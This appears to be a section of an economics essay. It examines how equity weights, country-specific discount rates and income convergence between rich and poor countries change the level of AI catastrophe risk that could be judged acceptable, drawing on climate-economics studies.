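The pneumococcal vaccine reached poor countries quickly because donors promised in advance to buy it for them. Lenacapavir arrived even faster, but the first deliveries were far too small to treat everyone who could benefit. During the COVID-19 pandemic, rich countries bought most of the early vaccine supply for themselves, and a longevity drug that everyone wanted at once might spread in the same way.

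Delay alone has a modest effect on the cutoff. Suppose that AI adds one year to lives in the rich bloc immediately and four years in the poor bloc after a ten-year wait. If people with an average of 40 years left face the same risk of death each year, about 78% of those in the poor bloc live long enough to benefit. Their average gain falls to 3.1 years, and the global cutoff at η = 1 falls from 8.5% to 6.7%. The poor bloc's average gain would match the rich bloc's one year only if the wait lasted about 55 years. But the loss falls entirely on people who die during the wait. Someone with advanced AIDS in 1996 might have had a year or two to live, so she would have gained nothing from treatment that arrived ten years later.

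Many early deaths in poor countries have causes that existing medicine can prevent or treat, such as malaria and diarrhoea. People often need a cheap drug, clean water or a clinic within reach, not a superintelligence. AI tools like the one in Kenya, which runs on a model OpenAI released in 2024, already exist too. If existing medicine and existing AI would eventually provide three of the poor bloc's four extra years, a dangerous new system would add only one year in each bloc. The cutoff would then be 2.5% with or without equity weights.

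Stopping ageing is different, because no existing medicine can do it. It could therefore be a dangerous AI's main contribution to health, and it would help people who are likely to reach old age, who are more common in rich countries. Equity weights would raise the cutoff only if poor countries could afford the treatment and their people survived childhood, childbirth and infection long enough to need it.

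## When AI changes the incomes on which the weights depend

Equity weights depend on incomes, which can change greatly within a lifetime. The incomes in this table come from *Discounting, Inequalities and Economic Convergence* (Gollier, 2010). The weights are new calculations that use η = 1 and take North American income in each year as the reference.

| Region | Income per person, 1969 | Income per person, 2009 | Weight on a dollar, 1969 | Weight on a dollar, 2009 |
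|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | $20,745 | $41,213 | 1 | 1 |
| China | $128 | $2,494 | 162 | 17 |
| South Asia | $247 | $814 | 84 | 51 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | $1,030 | $997 | 20 | 41 |

Equity weights set in 1969 would have been badly wrong by 2009. In 1969, a dollar in China would have counted eight times as much as a dollar in sub-Saharan Africa. By 2009, it would have counted less than half as much as one in sub-Saharan Africa, because Chinese incomes had risen almost twentyfold while African incomes had stagnated.

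AI could change incomes faster than this. The acceptable risk therefore depends on which year's incomes set the weights, how fast poor countries would have grown without AI, and how much gains decades from now count.

### Weights before and after AI

As the earlier tenfold example showed, weights based on incomes before AI overstate large gains. Under these weights, a poor person's rise from $4,000 to $40,000 counts as 9, although it adds only 2.3 to her logarithmic utility. Weights based on incomes after AI understate the gain, because they weight even her first extra dollar as if she already had an income of $40,000. Her gain is 0.9 in units of $40,000, and her weight is now one, so the gain counts as only 0.9.

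Both errors are small for gains of the size in the WTO scenarios, but they grow quickly with the size of the gain and with η:

| Poor person's gain | With pre-AI weights | With post-AI weights | True gain in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15%, η = 1 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Tenfold, η = 1 | 9 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Tenfold, η = 2 | 90 | 0.9 | 9 |

An income between the starting and final incomes would give the right weight. For the tenfold rise, it is about $15,600 at η = 1 and $12,600 at η = 2. But finding that income requires the same utility calculation that the weights were supposed to replace.

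Fixed pre-AI weights overstate large proportional gains more than small ones, so they exaggerate the benefit of poor countries catching up. If AI doubles consumption in the rich bloc and multiplies it by ten in the poor one, a poor person's gain counts nine times as much as a rich person's under pre-AI weights (9 against 1), but it is only 3.3 times as large in utility (2.3 against 0.69). When poor countries gain most, equity weighting with pre-AI weights therefore raises the cutoff by too much.

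Post-AI weights can completely hide the benefit of catch-up. If AI gave everyone the same income, every post-AI weight would be one, and the calculation would count every dollar equally even though four-fifths of the world's people had just escaped poverty.

### Growth that would have happened anyway

Incomes in poor countries may catch up without AI. Suppose that the poor bloc grows 2.5 percentage points a year faster than the rich bloc whatever happens. After 40 years, rich people have 3.7 times as much as poor people instead of ten times. If AI adds 14% to consumption in the rich bloc and 8% in the poor one, and v is 6 everywhere, the cutoffs depend on when the gain arrives:

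| Arrival of the gain | Income gap without AI | Poor bloc's share of world income | Unweighted cutoff | Cutoff at η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 to 1 | 29% | 2.05% | 1.53% |
| In 20 years | 6.1 to 1 | 40% | 1.94% | 1.53% |
| In 40 years | 3.7 to 1 | 52% | 1.81% | 1.53% |

The difference between the two cutoffs shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3 percentage points. Only the unweighted cutoff moves, because the poor bloc's share of world income rises while its share of the population stays at 80%. Equity weights matter less in a more equal world, but they still lower the cutoff as long as the poor bloc remains poorer and gains a smaller percentage.

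The percentages may also change. The economist Thomas Schelling made a similar point about climate change when he warned against imposing the future climate on today's poor countries, since they would probably depend less on farming by then. According to Tol (2026), in *The neglected contributions of Thomas C. Schelling*, most climate models still leave this out. Tol estimates that the social cost of carbon is $126 per tonne of carbon lower if vulnerability falls as countries get richer than if it stays constant.

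Economic growth would probably make AI more useful in poor countries, because richer countries have more office work and better internet access. If the poor bloc's gain rose from 8% to 11% over the 40 years, the difference between the cutoffs would shrink further, to about 0.14 percentage points.

### Catch-up brought forward

Ordinary growth matters even more when AI mainly makes poor countries rich. If AI makes the poor bloc ten times richer and the bloc would otherwise stay poor forever, the cutoff with logarithmic utility is 31%. But if the same catch-up would have happened 20 years later anyway, AI provides only 20 years of higher income. With a discount rate of 2% a year on utility, those years make up about a third of the value of the future, so the cutoff falls to about 10%.

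| Years by which AI brings catch-up forward | Discount rate 1% | Discount rate 2% | Discount rate 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| 20 | 6% | 10% | 17% |
| 40 | 10% | 17% | 24% |
| Catch-up would never have happened | 31% | 31% | 31% |

In these new calculations, the whole tenfold rise happens at once, with or without AI. Patience lowers the cutoff, as it did in Jones's model with an upper limit on utility. Extinction would also destroy the centuries after both paths reach the same income, so someone who cares about those centuries should be reluctant to risk them for a 20-year head start.

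A head start can still be valuable. If the poor bloc would catch up in 20 years anyway, bringing that catch-up forward justifies a 10% catastrophe risk at the 2% discount rate, while making the rich bloc permanently ten times richer justifies only 8%.

However, a sudden tenfold rise without AI is not realistic. If the poor bloc grows 2.5 percentage points a year faster than the rich one, it needs 92 years to catch up. The cutoff for an AI that closes the gap immediately is then about 17% at the 2% discount rate. The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on how fast poor countries are forecast to grow without AI.

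### Are poor countries catching up?

Tests in the 1990s found little evidence that poor countries had been catching up since the 1960s, and over longer periods they had fallen further behind. *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) repeated the tests with 25 more years of data and found a trend towards convergence since 1990 and actual convergence since 2000. *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Subramanian and Sandefur, 2021) also found that poorer countries have been catching up slowly since the mid-1990s.

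Patel and colleagues attribute the change mainly to faster growth in developing countries, where growth also became much less volatile. Kremer and colleagues attribute it partly to slower growth in the richest countries. If that is right, AI could end convergence by speeding up growth in rich countries, without harming poor ones.

Acemoglu and Molina argue in *Converging to Converge* that Kremer and colleagues' results come from leaving out country fixed effects, which allow for lasting differences between countries. If they are right, the catch-up has been wrongly explained and is a poor basis for forecasting whether it will continue. But the weights depend only on the incomes countries have actually reached, which the objection does not change.

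It is less clear whether convergence has continued. Both main studies date from 2021, and many developing countries have grown more slowly since the pandemic than before it. The Center for Global Development post accepts that countries have converged since 2000, but warns that weaker democratic government and climate change threaten the trend, and that AI might too. Tests of convergence also usually count each country once, whereas the cutoff at η = 1 counts people. Slow growth in ten small African countries could weaken the measured trend but matter less for the cutoff than fast growth in India.

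The assumption that the whole poor bloc grows 2.5 percentage points a year faster is therefore only an illustration. In Gollier's figures for 1969 to 2009, China grew 5.7 points a year faster than North America and South Asia 1.3 points faster, while sub-Saharan Africa grew 1.8 points more slowly.

National averages can also overstate how far poor people have caught up. Pande and Enevoldsen point out in *Growing Pains* that inequality within countries rose while countries converged, so convergence is less good news for the world's poor than it seems. Suppose that average consumption in the poor bloc rises from $4,000 to $10,900 relative to a rich person's $40,000, but most people there reach only $8,000. At η = 1, an extra dollar for them should count five times as much as a dollar for a rich person, but a weight based on the average would count it only 3.7 times as much.

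### Discounting country by country

A calculation over several decades also needs a way to compare a dollar in 2065 with a dollar today. Economists usually start from the Ramsey rule, named after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = pure time preference + η × growth rate of consumption.

Pure time preference is the rate at which the calculation discounts welfare merely because it comes later. The growth term accounts for richer people in the future gaining less from an extra dollar. It uses the same η as the equity weights, since both compare the value of a dollar to a richer person with its value to a poorer one.

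Growth rates differ between countries, so discount rates should too. With time preference of 1% and η = 1, Gollier's growth figures give a discount rate of 2.7% a year for North America, 8.4% for China and 0.9% for sub-Saharan Africa. At these rates, an extra dollar in 2009 was worth 34% of an extra dollar in 1969 for North America, 3% for China and 69% for sub-Saharan Africa. A single global rate would have greatly overvalued later gains in China and undervalued them in sub-Saharan Africa.

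With logarithmic utility, fast catch-up therefore makes later gains count for less only if those gains are fixed in dollars. Suppose a free AI tutor is worth $400 a year to a person who consumes $4,000 a year, or 10% of her consumption. If consumption grows by 4% a year, a person in her position in 40 years will consume about $20,000, and the same tutor will be worth 2% of that. But if AI raises consumption by 10% at every income level, the gain grows with income and, apart from time preference, counts as much in 40 years as it does today. At η = 2, even this 10% gain would count only a fifth as much in 40 years as it does today.

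### Counting growth twice

Equity weights and the Ramsey rule both correct for rising incomes, so it is easy to make the same correction twice. Suppose that the rich bloc grows by 1.5% a year and the poor bloc by 4%. With time preference of 1% and η = 1, their discount rates are 2.5% and 5%. The value of an extra dollar in the poor bloc in 40 years, relative to a dollar in the rich bloc today, comes out the same in two ways:

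- today's equity weight of 10, discounted at the poor bloc's 5%, gives 1.35
- the equity weight of 3.7 in 40 years, discounted at the rich bloc's 2.5%, also gives 1.35.

If an analyst combines the later weight of 3.7 with the poor bloc's discount rate, the answer is 0.5. This counts the poor bloc's faster growth twice, in the smaller equity weight and in the higher discount rate.

Climate economists have made this mistake. Anthoff and colleagues found that earlier estimates by Tol, a co-author of their paper, had combined weights based on future incomes with each region's own discount rate. They estimated that this put the equity-weighted social cost of carbon off by a factor of two. In a calculation for AI, the same mistake would undervalue gains in poor countries that were catching up.

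### Equity weights under different growth forecasts

Anthoff and colleagues also tested how the effect of equity weights depends on economic growth. They ran FUND, a climate model with 16 regions, under five scenarios for population and income up to 2300. With no time preference, equity weights based on American income multiplied the estimated damage from carbon emissions by roughly 10 to 15.

With time preference of 3% a year and no equity weights, FUND projected a small net benefit from extra emissions in all five scenarios, because the early effects of warming included some gains and the later losses were heavily discounted. Equity weights made this benefit larger in three scenarios and smaller in a fourth. In the fifth, which had the slowest economic growth, they turned it into a net loss. Sub-Saharan Africa stayed poor for longest, so its relatively small losses got a very high weight.

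These results are about climate damage, but their lesson about method also applies to AI. Two analysts could agree on who gains from AI and on the value of η, yet disagree about the effect of the weights because one expects Nigeria to grow quickly without AI and the other does not. In the published version of their paper, Anthoff and colleagues also conclude that the effect of changing η depends on the scenario.

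One reason is that η affects comparisons across time as well as between countries. In the example where the poor bloc grows by 4% a year, raising η from 1 to 2 increases the value of a dollar there in 40 years from 1.35 to 2.7 times that of a dollar for a rich person today. But it lowers the value from 14% to 3% of that of a dollar for a poor person today. A higher η therefore favours both poor countries and gains that reach them soon.

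Using separate numbers for inequality between countries and inequality over time would avoid this. Anthoff and Emmerling did so in a later paper and found that equity weighting raised the social cost of carbon by a factor of about 2.5 from an American perspective, less than earlier studies had found.

### Schelling's objection

Schelling doubted that the Ramsey rule applies when one group pays and another benefits. *Intergenerational discounting* (Schelling, 1995) argued that time preference concerns people who postpone their own consumption, whereas rich countries would bear the cost of cutting emissions for decades and the benefits would go mainly to the descendants of people in poor countries. *Intergenerational and International Discounting* (2000) called emissions cuts a foreign aid programme and said they should compete with aid that helps the very poor today "rather than their much-better-off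 descendants".

With η = 1 and no time preference, an extra dollar for a poor person today counts ten times as much as one for a rich person today. If incomes in the poor bloc grow by 4% a year, an extra dollar for someone there in 40 years still counts twice as much as one for a rich person today. By this measure, an extra dollar does about five times as much good for a poor person today as for one of their descendants.

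Poor people also bear the risk of the AI gamble. If AI raises incomes in Malawi only after 40 years, a 50-year-old Malawian today risks her life for people who will be richer than she ever was. As Schelling remarked, we rarely choose to transfer consumption from poorer people to richer ones.

Aid could give poor people 8% more without risking anyone's life. For each rich person on $40,000 there are four poor people on $4,000, so the transfer would cost $1,280 per rich person, or 3.2% of that person's consumption. If nobody sends the money, AI's benefit to poor countries still counts in full. But people in rich countries who want a dangerous AI for the sake of the poor should explain why they don't prefer the transfer.

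The corresponding question arises in climate policy, where many people in rich countries express great concern for the grandchildren of people they do little to help now. Tol calls this the Schelling Paradox. He considers several explanations, including that causing harm is worse than failing to help, and finds none satisfactory. That distinction may matter more for AI, where the harm is a risk of killing everyone.

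Aid does not always work as well as the $1,280 example assumes. Tol reports mixed results from the few studies that compare aid with emissions cuts, and their models treat aid as an untargeted transfer of income. The best programmes did much better than such transfers. Early warnings and storm shelters cut the death toll of major storms and floods in Bangladesh from hundreds of thousands to hundreds, and malaria deaths in Africa fell by half. But donors' money for Africa's Great Green Wall, an anti-desertification project, either disappeared or was misspent.

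Poor countries may also fail to grow. Matthew Rendall, in *Discounting, Climate Change, and the Ecological Fallacy*, argues that even if our descendants will be richer on average, we cannot justify discounting their gains and losses in the futures where they are not. Suppose people in the poor bloc are equally likely to reach $20,000 in 40 years or stay at $4,000. Their average income is $12,000, which gives an equity weight of 3.3. But the weight is 2 if they reach $20,000 and 10 if they stay at $4,000, so on average it is 6. If AI helps poor countries mainly in futures where they would otherwise have stagnated, its benefits should get a weight above 6.

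### Convergence and the discount rate

Gollier studied how catch-up affects the discount rate for a project in which everyone in the world pays the same amount now and receives the same amount later. The published version of his paper, *Discounting, Inequality and Economic Convergence* (2015), shows that lasting relative inequality does not change the rate if relative risk aversion is constant. Expected convergence raises the rate if "relative prudence", which measures how strongly people save in response to uncertainty, is above one. With the utility functions used in this field, relative prudence equals γ + 1, so this condition always holds.

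To see why, suppose two equally large groups consume $4,000 and $40,000 per person, γ is 2, and one group's consumption doubles over the next 40 years while the other's stays the same. If the rich group's consumption doubles, poor people are as poor as before and a dollar remains nearly as valuable on average, so the discount rate is about 0.02% a year. If the poor group's doubles, poverty becomes much less severe and the rate is 3.4%. In that case, the project would take money from very poor people and return it when they were better off, so it needs a higher return to be worthwhile.

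In the 2010 version, Gollier used his 13 regions to estimate the size of the effect, with γ = 2 and no time preference. Convergence raised the discount rate from 1.96% to 4.06%. (That version's abstract gives more than 6%, which does not match the calculation in the text.) Much of the increase comes from China. Without China, the rate rises only from 2.97% to 3.58%, and the convergence in the data is no longer statistically significant.

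Gollier's rate is not automatically right for an AI calculation, because AI would not give everyone the same number of dollars. If AI raised everyone's consumption by the same percentage, convergence would not affect the value of later gains at η = 1. Gollier's rate does apply to gains that are equal in dollars, such as a free service that everyone values at $80, and for those gains expected convergence makes early arrival more important.

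### More to lose after catching up

Catch-up also changes how much risk a country should accept afterwards. While AI is making a poor country richer, each percentage point of growth greatly improves people's lives. Once they are rich, they have more to lose in a catastrophe and less to gain from further growth. The table below gives the highest risk a person would accept for 12% more consumption. In the combined curve, utility is logarithmic up to $40,000 and bounded beyond that.

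| Consumption | v, logarithmic utility | Cutoff for another 12% | v, combined curve | Cutoff for another 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 3.7 | 3.2% | 3.7 | 3.2% |
| $40,000 | 6.0 | 2.0% | 6.0 | 2.0% |
| $400,000 | 8.3 | 1.4% | 69 | 0.17% |

Someone with $4,000 would therefore accept a 2.5% risk for 12% more consumption, but would refuse the same offer after AI had made her ten times richer. After a second tenfold rise, she would refuse almost any risk for a 12% gain under the combined curve.

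How fast tolerance for risk falls depends on how v changes with income, which is uncertain. If the value of life is proportional to income, as Viscusi and Masterman recommend assuming, v stays at 6 and the cutoff stays at 2% through the first tenfold rise in income. With the elasticity of 1.5 that Robinson and colleagues prefer, v rises from 1.9 to 6 and the cutoff falls from 6.3% to 2%. Both recommendations come from comparisons between countries, but a country that AI enriched within a decade might keep its old attitudes to risk for a while.

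Jones's model shows what falling tolerance means for a risk that continues as long as the AI runs. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year in both blocs and brings a 2% annual risk of extinction. By Jones's rule, people in the rich bloc would never turn it on, because their v of 6 is already above the stopping point of 5. With logarithmic utility, people in the poor bloc start with a v of 3.7 and would run it for 13 years, until they had about $14,700 each, at a total risk of 23%. Adding up everyone's utility, which is the same as equity weighting at η = 1, leads to running the AI for about eight years, at a total risk of 15%.

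As in Jones's original version, this calculation assumes that nothing grows while the AI is off. It also assumes that someone can turn the AI off. If a government in the poor bloc agreed to the risk on behalf of people with $4,000 a year, its citizens might want to stop 13 years later. By then, a foreign company might control the system and have customers who depend on it.
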